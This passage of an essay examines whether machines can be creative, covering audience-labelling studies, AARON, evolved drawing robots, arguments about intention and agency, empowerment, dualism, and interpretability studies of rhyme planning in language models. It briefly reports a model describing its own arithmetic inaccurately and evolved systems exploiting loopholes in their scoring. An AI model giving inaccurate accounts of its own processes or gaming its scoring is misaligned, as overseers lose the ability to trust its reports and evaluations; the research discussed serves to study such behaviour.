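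Larger studies of writing have found modest effects. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024. On average, people rated creative writing about 6 per cent lower when told that AI had been involved. In a 2025 study, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin showed 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside versions by GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The labels shifted preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever text people believed a human had written (Cohen's h = 0.28, conventionally a small effect). Both studies measured how much people liked or valued the writing, which is not quite the same as how creative they thought it was.

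Disclosure can also help a program. ANGELINA, a program that designs video games, entered two games in a competition in December 2013. Its makers disclosed that software had designed the first game but hid this for the second. Among 780 entries, the first came 282nd for innovation and the second 525th. For mood, they came 180th and 479th. One reviewer said the first game earned points for innovation because a program had made it, although Colton and his colleagues did not think the game itself was particularly innovative. The comparison is only suggestive, because the games were different and 70 people rated the first but only 26 rated the second.

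### Colours, weddings and creativity

These experiments show that judgements of creative work depend partly on what people believe about its origin, but they do not show that creativity itself depends on those beliefs. Jordanous (2016), in *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*, distinguishes the producer, the process, the product and the environment that receives it. Swapping a label changes only what people in that environment believe. GPT-4 wrote its passages in the same way whichever name was on them, and the people who saw the wrong name were mistaken about who wrote them.

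In 2014, Colton and his co-authors defended the more radical view that "X is creative" is short for "most people agree that they perceive X to be creative". They compared creativity to what the philosopher John Locke called a secondary quality, such as colour, which depends on a perceiver in a way that mass does not. They also held that someone with enough authority can sometimes make an artist creative by declaring it, as a registrar makes two people married.

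The comparison with colour supports a weaker conclusion than it was meant to support. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp but is still white, because its colour depends on how it looks to normal observers in ordinary light. If creativity is like colour, it depends on how the work seems to people who know how it came about, and an audience that believes a false commentary is like someone seeing the shirt under the red lamp. The comparison with marriage is weaker still, because the law gives registrars the power to marry people and nothing gives a museum director a similar power to make a painter creative.

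Their definition also has trouble with fraud. Suppose most people think a songwriter is creative, and one person discovers that she copied every song. That person would naturally say that most people are wrong about her, but under the definition this statement would be a contradiction.

Colton and Wiggins define their field as the study of systems whose behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". Because the observers must be unbiased, actual audiences can be wrong about whether a system is creative. If unbiased observers are those who know the facts and apply the same standards to people and machines, creativity may still depend on human standards, particularly standards of value, but whether a program meets those standards would depend on the program.

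### Hertzmann's doubts

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher, doubts that the field should be trying to make creative computers. In *Questions for Computational Creativity Research*, he agrees with Colton that process matters, but thinks this counts against calling programs creative. He imagines an employee who knows no Spanish and writes a Spanish poem by following exact rules. Readers love the poem, but Hertzmann thinks that the employee is not creative and that computers are in the same position. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the employee corresponds to the hardware that carries out the instructions, while Colton hopes to establish a claim about the whole system, including the rules.

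Hertzmann also regards "creative" as mainly a compliment to people who make unexpected leaps, and says that if we could fully state the rules of creativity, we would stop calling it creativity. Like Hausman's view, this excludes any program we understand, no matter what it does. His later account, in *What is Creativity?*, is more useful. He describes starting a painting with a vague idea, noticing that something else is emerging, and pursuing that instead. The Painting Fool can miss its target and choose different materials next time, but it cannot decide halfway through that a failed "bleary" portrait would make a good "calm" one and start working towards that.

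In *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), Hertzmann had offered a different argument, that art is a social act. People make art for one another, as they give gifts or hold conversations, so only something that can take part in social relationships can be an artist. This argument is about art and would not rule out a program being creative in mathematics. But it gives audiences a larger role than the labelling experiments do, because social relationships depend partly on how people treat each other. If enough people accepted The Painting Fool into their community, their acceptance might help make it an artist in this sense. It still would not make it true that the poetry program had decided to focus on lyricism.

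## Drawing robots: can a machine's work be its own?

Colton hoped that people would one day credit The Painting Fool with its own pictures. Harold Cohen made no such claim for AARON. Cohen was an established British painter when he learned to program in the late 1960s, and he worked on AARON from the early 1970s until his death in 2016. The first versions followed rules about lines, such as how to close a shape and keep it clear of its neighbours. He later added rules about how bodies bend, how plants branch and which colours go together. AARON made many choices at random within these rules, so it could keep drawing without repeating itself. But it had no camera to view its pictures with, and it could draw only the kinds of things Cohen had written rules for.

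Cohen said he would not call AARON creative until it did things that were not a direct result of what he had put into it. He also accepted that he, not AARON, judged the pictures. Later he attributed the creativity to the exchange between program and programmer, in which he studied AARON's drawings and then changed its rules.

Everything a program does results from something that somebody put into it, so Cohen's standard depends on what "direct" means. AARON drew elbows correctly because Cohen had programmed it with what he knew about elbows. A program that developed its own way of drawing would come closer to meeting the standard.

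### Robots without a signature

For about thirty years, the artist Paul Brown had been writing programs in the hope that their art would show no trace of his personal style. He had assumed that using code instead of a brush would be enough, but he came to think this "hopelessly naive". In 2000, as artist in residence at the University of Sussex, he asked whether he could evolve a process that left no such trace, since he had failed to design one. *The Drawbots*, by Brown, Bigge and colleagues, traces their project to this question. The project ran from May 2005 to October 2008, and its aim, according to Methods Network's *The Drawbots Project*, was to find the simplest robot whose behaviour people might describe as creative.

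Two members of the team were the philosopher Dustin Stokes and Jon Bird, one of the makers of the evolved radio. Bird and Stokes, in *Fractal Drawings*, start from two conditions for minimal creativity:

- **Agency.** No programmer or other outside agent imposes the behaviour. A remote-controlled robot fails this test. Bird and Stokes call this "no strings attached" agency, and it does not require thought or intention.
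- **Novelty.** The behaviour is new compared with the robot's own past or with what other robots in its population do.

They did not think these conditions were sufficient. Someone who puts their head in an oven and recites a shopping list is probably doing something new, and doing it freely, but nobody would call it creative. Their notion of agency is also much weaker than the one philosophers usually have in mind when they say creativity requires an agent.

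The first robots existed only in simulation. Each had two wheels, a pen, six sensors for detecting walls and one for detecting a line directly underneath. A small neural network linked the seven sensors to six motor units, making 42 connections. The researchers left the strengths of these connections to a genetic algorithm:

1. They started with 100 random strings of 0s and 1s, each of which encoded the connection strengths for one robot.
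2. Each robot drove around a walled arena and received a score, called its fitness.
3. They picked strings for the next generation at random, favouring those with high scores, and flipped each digit with a probability of one in a hundred.
4. They repeated this for 600 generations.

A robot gained points when its line sensor and its pen changed state at nearly the same time, for example when it detected a line and then lifted the pen. The score did not specify what a drawing should look like. Crashing into a wall ended the trial. The best robots drove once round the arena with the pen down, then on the second lap swung back and forth across this line, making short strokes beside it. Less successful robots went to a corner and moved back and forth over a single mark. When the researchers also rewarded covering the whole arena, the robots turned away from the walls and drew across the middle.

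Nobody had programmed the second lap, but the researchers had decided that pens and lines should go together. Bird, Husbands and colleagues tried to influence the marks less in later experiments, described in *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*. They scattered virtual "food" in the arena and gave a robot a point when its line crossed a piece. Drawing used up energy, and each piece counted only once. The best robots drew sweeping arcs that fanned out like the segments of an orange, with gaps just wider than a piece of food. A real robot running one of these evolved networks drew much the same pattern on a whiteboard, although its wheels slipped and the arcs came out closer together.

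The orange segments came from networks of 40 units, while networks of 20 units usually drew loops. When the researchers simulated the motors more realistically, the larger networks drew circles and the smaller ones spirals. Bird and colleagues took this as evidence that a robot's network shapes its drawings. The results also suggest that Brown's goal was harder to reach than it looked, because even drawings that expressed nobody's taste depended on someone's choice of the number of units, the motor model and the size of the food.

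### Who judges the drawings?

Bird and Stokes admitted that the first drawings were "not particularly aesthetically interesting". More seriously, the robots could not judge their own drawings. All the scoring took place outside the robot, and its line sensor covered a square only two millimetres across. A painter can step back, look at the whole canvas and decide it is finished, whereas these robots stopped only when they crashed or ran out of time. Critics said the robots were merely reacting.

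Bird and Stokes proposed giving the robots a preference for fractals, patterns whose parts resemble the whole. A robot could extend a fractal by working on one small area at a time, and would have a reason to stop once the pattern filled the arena. People also tend to like fractals. But the robots would need a way to detect them. If the researchers built the detector, critics could say the judgement was still the researchers' own. If the researchers supplied only raw camera images, a detector was unlikely to evolve before the project ended.

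In a simulation the following year, the team built the detector by hand. After 500 generations, the best robots followed the wall until they reached a fractal patch and stopped there. They could therefore tell fractals from random dots, but this doesn't show that they valued fractals. The team suggested that the robots' preference might be like a laboratory rat's hunger, which the rat did not choose either. But ignoring a fractal only lowered a robot's score, whereas a rat will starve if it ignores its hunger.

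The project's two aims also conflicted. Rewarding patterns that artists consider beautiful would have improved the drawings, but Bird and colleagues recognised that it would have made the robots less autonomous. Brown and colleagues added that even if the team built a creative robot, people might not recognise it as creative. Parisian critics had spat on paintings by Monet and his friends, and for a century few people considered Bach a major composer. One idea was to evolve an artificial judge, but somebody would then have to decide whether the judge was any good. With 15 months left, the team had "no clear solutions".

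Stokes and Paul later drew a more limited conclusion from the robots, that a constrained process can produce unpredictable results. The robots' bodies, their arena and the scoring constrained them tightly, and they still surprised their makers. Some people argue that creativity cannot have constraints because creative work is unpredictable and unpredictable results must come from processes without constraints. The robots refute the second premise, although dice would have been enough to do so.

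Other evolved systems have surprised their makers more. Bird and Paul Layzell's circuits became a radio because picking up an oscillation scored as well as generating one. In the 1990s Karl Sims, whose evolved pictures Boden discussed, also evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he rewarded speed. Some evolved to be tall and fall over, since the top of a falling tower moves fast. Sims had to change the test so that falling no longer scored well.

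The designers did not put either result in directly, so both seem to meet Cohen's standard. But a result does not belong to the machine just because nobody foresaw it. When a flask explodes unexpectedly, we do not call the explosion the flask's own work. Each search exploited a loophole in its designers' scoring, and we would need a further reason to credit the circuit or the creature with finding it.

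### Praise and responsibility

Many philosophers would say that a robot's drawings lack an agent who meant to make them. They usually begin with accidents, such as Gaut's spilled paint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pattern that looks pleasing from above. The pattern is new and attractive, but on this view it is not creative because the snowboarder did not intend to make it.

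Elliot Samuel Paul and Stokes have tried to explain why intention matters. Their argument, which Pearson and colleagues discuss, has roughly these steps:

1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. We should praise people only for what they are responsible for.
3. People are responsible, in the relevant sense, only for what they do intentionally.
4. So only someone who acts intentionally can be creative.

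If computers have no intentions, they cannot be creative. Paul and Stokes add that calling a sunset creative would be nonsense, and that people asked why they call something creative usually mention how it came about.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. "Creative" is usually a compliment, but so is "beautiful", and we call sunsets beautiful without praising anyone. The argument works only if "creative" is like "generous", which implies a responsible person, and that is close to what the argument was meant to prove. The second premise holds for moral praise, but we also admire singers for voices they were born with. A defender could reply that admiring a voice is different from praising what the singer does with it.

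The third premise is too strong. A careless driver is responsible for an accident that he did not intend. Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan also point out that artists often have no clear idea of what they are making until they have made it. But a songwriter who is surprised by a tune was usually trying to write a song, whereas the snowboarder was not trying to draw anything. The agency condition is most plausible if it requires only a general intention, like the songwriter's intention to write a song.

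Even then, the examples do not establish the agency condition. The person who knocked over the paint had no intention of making a picture, but was also merely lucky, and we cannot tell from the example which of these facts matters. The Sussex robots also had no intentions in the ordinary sense, but the best of them drew orange segments from many different starting positions, so the segments were not a fluke. The spilled paint is good evidence that creativity cannot be an accident, but that is a weaker requirement than the agency condition.

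Responsibility may also come in degrees. Beghetto and Karwowski's *Creative Agency Unbound* cites Oliver Bown and Jon McCormack's definition of a system's creative agency as "the degree to which [it] is responsible for a creative output". On this definition, AARON's drawings could be mostly Cohen's and partly AARON's. But a system can be responsible for a result simply by causing it, as a faulty brake is responsible for a crash, whereas Paul and Stokes mean the kind of responsibility that deserves praise.

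### A robot with something to lose

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, think that programs could have intentions of their own, but that existing ones do not. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, which has to answer truthfully. It says it painted a portrait in a certain way because of a newspaper article, which it read because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. However long the questioning goes on, the program never gives a reason of its own. They also read Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine's "pretensions" as a point about motives.

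Their solution starts with living things. An organism has to keep finding energy and repairing itself or it dies, so some things are good or bad *for it*, whatever anyone else wants. Guckelsberger and colleagues adopt two conditions from work by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. A system with goals of its own must maintain its own existence, and it must change its behaviour when it nears the limits of what it can survive. Because no fixed set of responses can deal with every danger, such a system will sometimes have to do something that is both new and valuable to it. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this "adaptive creativity".

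To build such a system, one needs a quantity for it to maximise. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, had proposed empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what it will sense next. It is defined as

E = max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that it senses afterwards. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, or the number of bits that the action reveals about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. If each action has one certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

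Suppose a robot on a grid can try to move north, south, east or west and can sense which square it is on.

| Situation | Possible squares after one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| In a corner, with two moves blocked | 3 (two neighbours, or the same square) | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Flat battery | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| Open floor, but the wheels ignore the command and turn at random | 4 | 0 bits |

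On the open floor, the robot can reach four squares, which gives two bits, because it takes two yes-or-no answers to pick out one of four. In the last case the robot can still end up on any of the four squares, but its choice doesn't affect which one, so empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore measures control and not just variety. It can also be calculated over several moves. For example, two moves on an open floor can lead to nine squares, which gives about 3.17 bits.

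A robot that maximised empowerment would tend to leave corners and, if it looked far enough ahead, to recharge before its battery ran out, without a separate rule for either. Guckelsberger and colleagues cite simulations in which such agents adapt to keep themselves going. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) develops a similar idea, drawing on Heidegger and Nietzsche to derive drives to survive and to keep options open from the fact that an embodied agent can die. McGregor, Mora McGinity and Griffiths also argued in *How Many Robots Does It Take?* (2015) that creative systems must have bodies, because creativity is a search for goals in a changing environment rather than the pursuit of a fixed one.

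One objection is that asking why the robot acts as it does still leads back to the programmer, who told it to maximise empowerment. But people did not choose to want to stay alive either, and we still regard this as their own goal. If every goal had to rest only on goals the agent had chosen, nobody would have a goal of their own. On this account, a goal is the agent's own because the agent's existence really depends on it. Empowerment only approximates this dependence, since a robot that looks one move ahead has two bits of empowerment on an open floor whether its battery will last for ten moves or ten thousand.

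Escaping a corner is also a long way from making a drawing. Guckelsberger and colleagues offer empowerment only as a candidate and say that the gap between minimal agents and human creativity has yet to be closed. They expect people to overlook the creativity of agents whose bodies and needs are very different from ours, a worry Brown and colleagues also had about their robots. Their theory gives a plausible account of how a machine's *goals* could be its own, but only building such machines could show whether pursuing those goals would ever lead them to produce anything we would call creative.

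### Does the machine have to be curious?

The philosopher Lindsay Brainard argues that creativity also requires curiosity, a motivation to find things out, and that current AI lacks it. Roboticists have built robots with what they call curiosity. Guckelsberger and colleagues describe *Curious Whispers*, a project by Rob Saunders and colleagues in which simple robots play tunes to one another. Each robot prefers tunes that differ moderately from those it has heard, and it makes up its own when the others' tunes are too similar or too different.

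If curiosity is a tendency to seek out moderately unfamiliar things, these robots have it. Guckelsberger and colleagues deny that this curiosity gives the robots goals of their own, since it is unclear how hearing interesting tunes helps a robot keep existing. Brainard could say that real curiosity involves caring about the answer, but curiosity in that sense is as hard to establish in a machine as intention.

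Creative people also may not all be curious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the engineer Paul MacCready, who built a prize-winning human-powered aircraft in 1977 because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. He may have become curious once he started, but his invention would hardly be less creative if he had thought only about the debts.

### Tuning and ability

Langland-Hassan (2026) suggests replacing intention with tuning. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, although the guitar does not intend them to. He thinks training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that experience and genes have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. A song can come from Young's subconscious without being intended or accidental. Tuning addresses the gap in the argument from spilled paint because it excludes accidents without requiring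 intentions.

Pearson and colleagues agree with the general idea but think that tuning is too vague and too easy to achieve, because a machine might express its tuning by producing the same picture over and over. They also object that one good result would not show an observer that a machine was tuned. The first objection is sound, and the guitar itself is an example. The second is about evidence. A machine that painted one fine picture and then broke down might have been tuned, even if nobody could tell.

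They equate creativity with the ability to keep producing new, valuable and surprising things. An intention is one sign of this ability, and there are several others:

- a record of repeated success;
- results that are neither routine nor random;
- an explanation of how and why the work came about;
- knowledge that someone designed the system to do such things;
- a capacity to adapt when something gets in the way.

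No single sign is necessary. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* involved planning and many smaller creative successes, so we can infer that she could have written another. Pearson and colleagues also weaken the link between creativity and praise. When we call a person creative, we usually praise them, but when we call a machine creative, we may only be expressing approval of what it can do.

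This explains why intentions seem so important without making them a requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to treating creativity as merely an ability. Someone can have the ability to learn Swahili and never learn it, but we would not call someone creative if they had many chances to create something and never took them. On this view, a creative person must also be disposed to use the ability. The objection matters less for programs, which generally do what they can do whenever someone runs them.

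A bigger problem is that the machine with more ability may not be the one whose work is more its own. AARON produced varied and attractive pictures for decades, so it did well on the first two signs, but Cohen wrote its rules. The Sussex robots found their own way of drawing but usually drew the same few patterns. AARON has the better claim to creativity if creativity is an ability, but the robots have the better claim by Cohen's standard.

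Pearson and colleagues reply that programmers and users cannot take credit for what today's large models produce, because they cannot foresee it. The same inference failed for the exploding flask, and Cohen did not foresee AARON's individual drawings either. A better reply is that an ability can belong to whoever has it now, wherever it came from. A violinist's technique is their own even if a teacher taught them all of it. But the violinist also decides when and what to play, and it is less clear that AARON decided anything.

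### Counting the word "creative"

Pearson and colleagues support their theory by searching for the phrase "creative AI" in Google's collection of digitised books up to 2022 and in online news from 2010 to 2022. For comparison, they also searched for "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". "Creative AI" had become more common in both collections, and in books its use rose sharply from about 2017.

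They acknowledge that some of these writers may have been denying that AI is creative, or just reporting the debate. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" means software for designers. Writers also mentioned AI of every kind more often in these years. If mentions of AI increased tenfold and the same share of them included the word "creative", the count for "creative AI" would increase tenfold without anyone changing their mind. Correcting for these problems would require dividing the count by total mentions of AI and reading a sample of the sentences to see what the writers meant. In surveys such as Moruzzi's, people at least state their own views.

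The counts can show that writers no longer find the phrase "creative AI" odd, which slightly weakens Paul and Stokes's appeal to how people talk. But people also talk about smartphones without believing that phones are intelligent, so the counts cannot show that any AI is creative. Pearson and colleagues accept that usage does not refute the agency condition, but they think a theory of creativity should broadly fit the way people use the word. That is a fair demand on a theory of the word's meaning, though a defender of the agency condition could still say that people have the right concept of creativity and are mistaken about the machines they apply it to.

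Pearson and colleagues define intentional agency as acting on *conscious* goals. Others think a system can have intentions without consciousness if it pursues goals and adapts its behaviour to reach them. McClelland (2026) observes that supporters of machine creativity lose nothing by taking this second view, and that the result is a "dialectical stalemate". New findings about how machines work may not end it. There is evidence that language models plan some of their words ahead, which counts against the claim that they never represent a result before producing it. But this evidence will not persuade anyone who thinks a plan must be conscious to count as an intention.

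## Creative programs and the argument against mind–body dualism

A machine that made plans and meanings of its own would also bear on an older question, whether human minds are physical. Mind–body dualism is the view that they are not. René Descartes, its most famous defender, imagined that a demon was deceiving him about everything he perceived. He found that he could doubt the existence of his body but not of his own thinking, and he concluded that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing. In 1637 he also predicted that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

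Most philosophers of mind have since abandoned Descartes's dualism. When Dennett and Searle argued in print over consciousness in 1995, each accused the other of dualism. McGregor and colleagues, who described this dispute in 2014, thought that creative programs could provide experimental evidence against dualism, which the philosophers lacked.

### The argument and its circularity

Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

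1. If making new meaning happens in an immaterial mind, no purely physical thing can do it.
2. A computer is purely physical, and everything its programs do reduces to the workings of the hardware.
3. Some computer makes things that are new, valuable and meaningful, and makes them in a suitably creative way.
4. So making new meaning does not require an immaterial mind.

The argument would only remove a reason for believing in an immaterial mind. It would not show that people lack one, since people might do with an immaterial mind what computers do without one. McGregor and colleagues also do not claim that a creative computer would be conscious, so a dualist who thinks that only conscious experience is immaterial could accept every step. The argument is a stronger objection to Descartes, who thought that a machine could not even hold a conversation.

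McGregor and colleagues noticed a problem with the experiment themselves. Nobody thinks that part of a computer is in an immaterial realm, so anyone who agrees that a computer is creative has already given up the view that creativity needs such a realm. They call this a "tautology", because the experiment succeeds only if we assume what it was meant to prove. A committed dualist who is shown a splendid poem by a computer will say that it merely looks like creative work.

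This problem is less serious than they suggest. In any valid argument, someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument is circular only if we have no reason to believe the premise apart from the conclusion. If a dualist writes down in advance what a machine would have to do to count as creative, and a machine then does it, the dualist has a reason to accept premise 3 that does not depend on materialism. Descartes proposed something like this kind of test for conversation. It is hard to find a test of creativity that both sides would accept beforehand, and the disputes over EMI and The Painting Fool suggest that this is hard even among people who are not dualists.

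### The Chinese room and the rock

One can also reject premise 3 without being a dualist. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot tell from meaningless squiggles, and a set of rules in English for matching one batch with another. He follows the rules and produces answers that look as if a native speaker wrote them. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

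The room could produce a new and valuable Chinese poem, so the thought experiment is not a problem for anyone who accepts the standard definition of creativity. But McGregor and colleagues want the machine's products to mean something because of how the machine itself works, and according to Searle nothing in the room understands what the symbols mean. A common reply, which also applies to Hertzmann's employee with the Spanish poem, is that the whole system may understand even if the person following the rules does not. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules and still not understand. This shows that he would not understand, but it may not rule out understanding in the process he is carrying out.

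Searle's argument doesn't support dualism. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* he writes that "only a machine could think", and he counts the brain as such a machine. He thinks the brain's causal powers produce thought and that a program alone lacks those powers. He therefore agrees that meaning requires no immaterial mind, but denies that a computer could be the evidence for this.

Hilary Putnam's argument threatens premise 2 instead. In 1988, he offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly, so over four seconds it passes through four different physical states, p1, p2, p3 and p4. An observer can define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4". Under this description, the rock also goes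 through A, B, A, B. The philosopher Oron Shagrir compares this with Searle's later claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

If Putnam is right, the hardware does not determine which program a machine is running. An observer has to decide, and a dualist could say that any meaning in the machine's work comes from the observer's immaterial mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementing an automaton takes more than this. The rock went through one sequence of states, and the observer chose the definitions afterwards to fit it. A computer running a chess program would also have replied suitably to moves its opponent did not make. Few physical systems meet that condition for a complicated program, and a rock does not. Shagrir argues that on Chalmers's account a single system can still implement more than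 one automaton at once. Observers may therefore have some choice about how to describe a computer, but much less than if they could find any program in any rock.

### What an observer should look for

McGregor and colleagues also proposed that observers look inside a program for something like mental representations, instead of relying on a commentary like the one from Colton's poetry program. This test borrows a picture of the mind that McGregor and colleagues reject, in which thoughts are items in a private inner space. Borrowing it is odd but not incoherent, since dualists could be wrong about what thoughts are made of and still be right that creative people have thoughts about what they are making.

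One of the two kinds of system that they thought might pass, a vector space model, describes a word by the words that occur near it. Suppose that in some collection of texts "rabbit" occurs four times near "fur", three times near "eat" and never near "engine". Its vector is (4, 3, 0). Let "mouse" be (3, 4, 0) and "car" be (0, 0, 5). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For "rabbit" and "mouse" this is

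(4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96,

where each 5 is the length of a vector. For "rabbit" and "car" it is 0. Vectors can also combine into phrases. One method, the Kronecker product, multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other. Combining (1, 2) with (3, 4) gives (3, 4, 6, 8), but combining (3, 4) with (1, 2) gives (3, 6, 4, 8). The order makes a difference, as it does in "dog bites man".

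The other candidate was the deep belief network, a many-layered neural network that Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced in 2006. It learned to recognise handwritten digits by learning to generate them. Each layer summarises patterns in the layer below, so a low layer might respond to lines and a higher one to whole shapes, somewhat as in the visual cortex.

Both systems appealed to McGregor and colleagues because programmers do not write the representations by hand, so an observer would have less reason to suspect that the programmers had done the creative part. The researchers also hoped that word vectors would have some of the "mysteriousness" of human thought. This hope is odd because observers are supposed to inspect the system, and a structure that nobody can interpret is not evidence of a thought about anything.

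### A rhyme chosen before the line

Today's language models share features with both candidates. They turn words into vectors and pass the vectors through many learned layers. For years researchers knew little about what the layers represented, but they have since developed ways to find out.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. The model produces one word at a time, so it might improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it. According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that it did roughly the former.

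To find out, they trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

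An active feature might have no effect, so the researchers changed the features and watched what happened.

- When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line leading to "habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature, which they had found in another poem, the final word changed. The same intervention at any other position did nothing.
- When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. One line about the moon now ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

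The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like".

This is good evidence of planning in the carrot poem, but weaker evidence about how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their tools had missed the plan. Inserting "green" shows that the model can write towards a word represented at the line break, but not that it would have represented one there without the intervention.

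### How widespread is it?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the carrot experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the difference between the states rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions to alter the model's internal state. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse." The change worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled. The descriptions can also include false details, so an observer who relied on them without such a test would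 be relying on another model's unverified account.

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude in this way, so several groups have looked for planning in models that anyone can download. Their results differ, partly because they define planning differently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes it both to produce a certain word later and to prepare for that word. For instance, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". In a Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), features for "accountant" helped to produce "an". The smallest models in the family always chose "a".

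Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in the larger Qwen models by altering features at the end of the first line, but the words before the new rhyme usually fit it no better than the original words had. These models mostly began the second line without planning its ending, then took the rhyme sound from the first line when they reached the end. They showed a few signs of planning over short phrases, such as "in the night".

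In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They too changed the rhyme by altering the end of the first line. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. It produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards it. They call this kind of planning "universal", which is fair if preparing for a rhyme over a few words counts as planning, but the result does not show that small models choose the final word before the line begins.

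Two other studies looked at the line break, where the plan appeared in Claude. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families. In the larger models, they could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. They then replaced this state with one from a poem that needed a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect on the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models had the information at the line break but relied instead on the word at the end of the first line.

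Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found nothing like Claude's plan in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one of them, replacing the whole state at the line break produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. When a word was inserted at the line break in the same model, it usually became the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin describes these results as a limit on where the Claude result applies rather than a refutation of it.

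The studies suggest that some language models choose a rhyme a line ahead, while others rhyme without doing so. Size seems to help, but the Llama result shows that size alone is not enough. All of these models are older or much smaller than the best systems of late 2026, so the negative results are weak evidence about those systems.

### Does a feature represent anything?

In one respect this is what McGregor and colleagues asked for, because observers found the plan by examining the model rather than from its own account. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows why McGregor and colleagues were right to distrust self-descriptions. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. But one part of the network had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had worked out that it ended in 5.

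Researchers face a practical version of Putnam's problem when they decide how to match a network's physical states with a description of what it is doing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly with any deep neural network if the matching rule can be as complicated as needed. Its experiments found almost perfect matches even in untrained networks with random weights. A claim to have found a plan in a network therefore means little unless the researchers limit how they can look for it. Lindsey and colleagues did better because they labelled their features before testing them, whereas the rock's states were labelled only after the event. They also took "green" from a different poem.

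Some critics would still deny that the feature represents a rabbit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a correspondence between a network's states and the world does not by itself make those states representations of the world, and that language models lack the non-linguistic representations people have of things like rabbits. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more permissive. It uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which internal states can acquire content through learning and feedback, as long as they reliably guide successful behaviour.

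Much of this disagreement does not matter for the planned rhyme. To plan a rhyme, a model needs to represent the *word* "rabbit", including how it sounds and which phrases can lead up to it, but it doesn't need to represent what rabbits are like. The "rabbit" feature meets the permissive standard for representing a word because it guides the model to a line that rhymes and makes sense. Searle's question, whether the finished line means anything to the model, is harder.

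Pearson and colleagues write that AI systems seem unable to represent their target outputs beforehand, "even approximately", or to desire them. If a representation need not be conscious, the rhyme experiments are a counterexample to the claim about representation, although the target was one word, less than a line away. They do not test whether the model desired anything. The plan is also loose enough to satisfy the spontaneity condition, since it settled how the line would end but not which words would come before.

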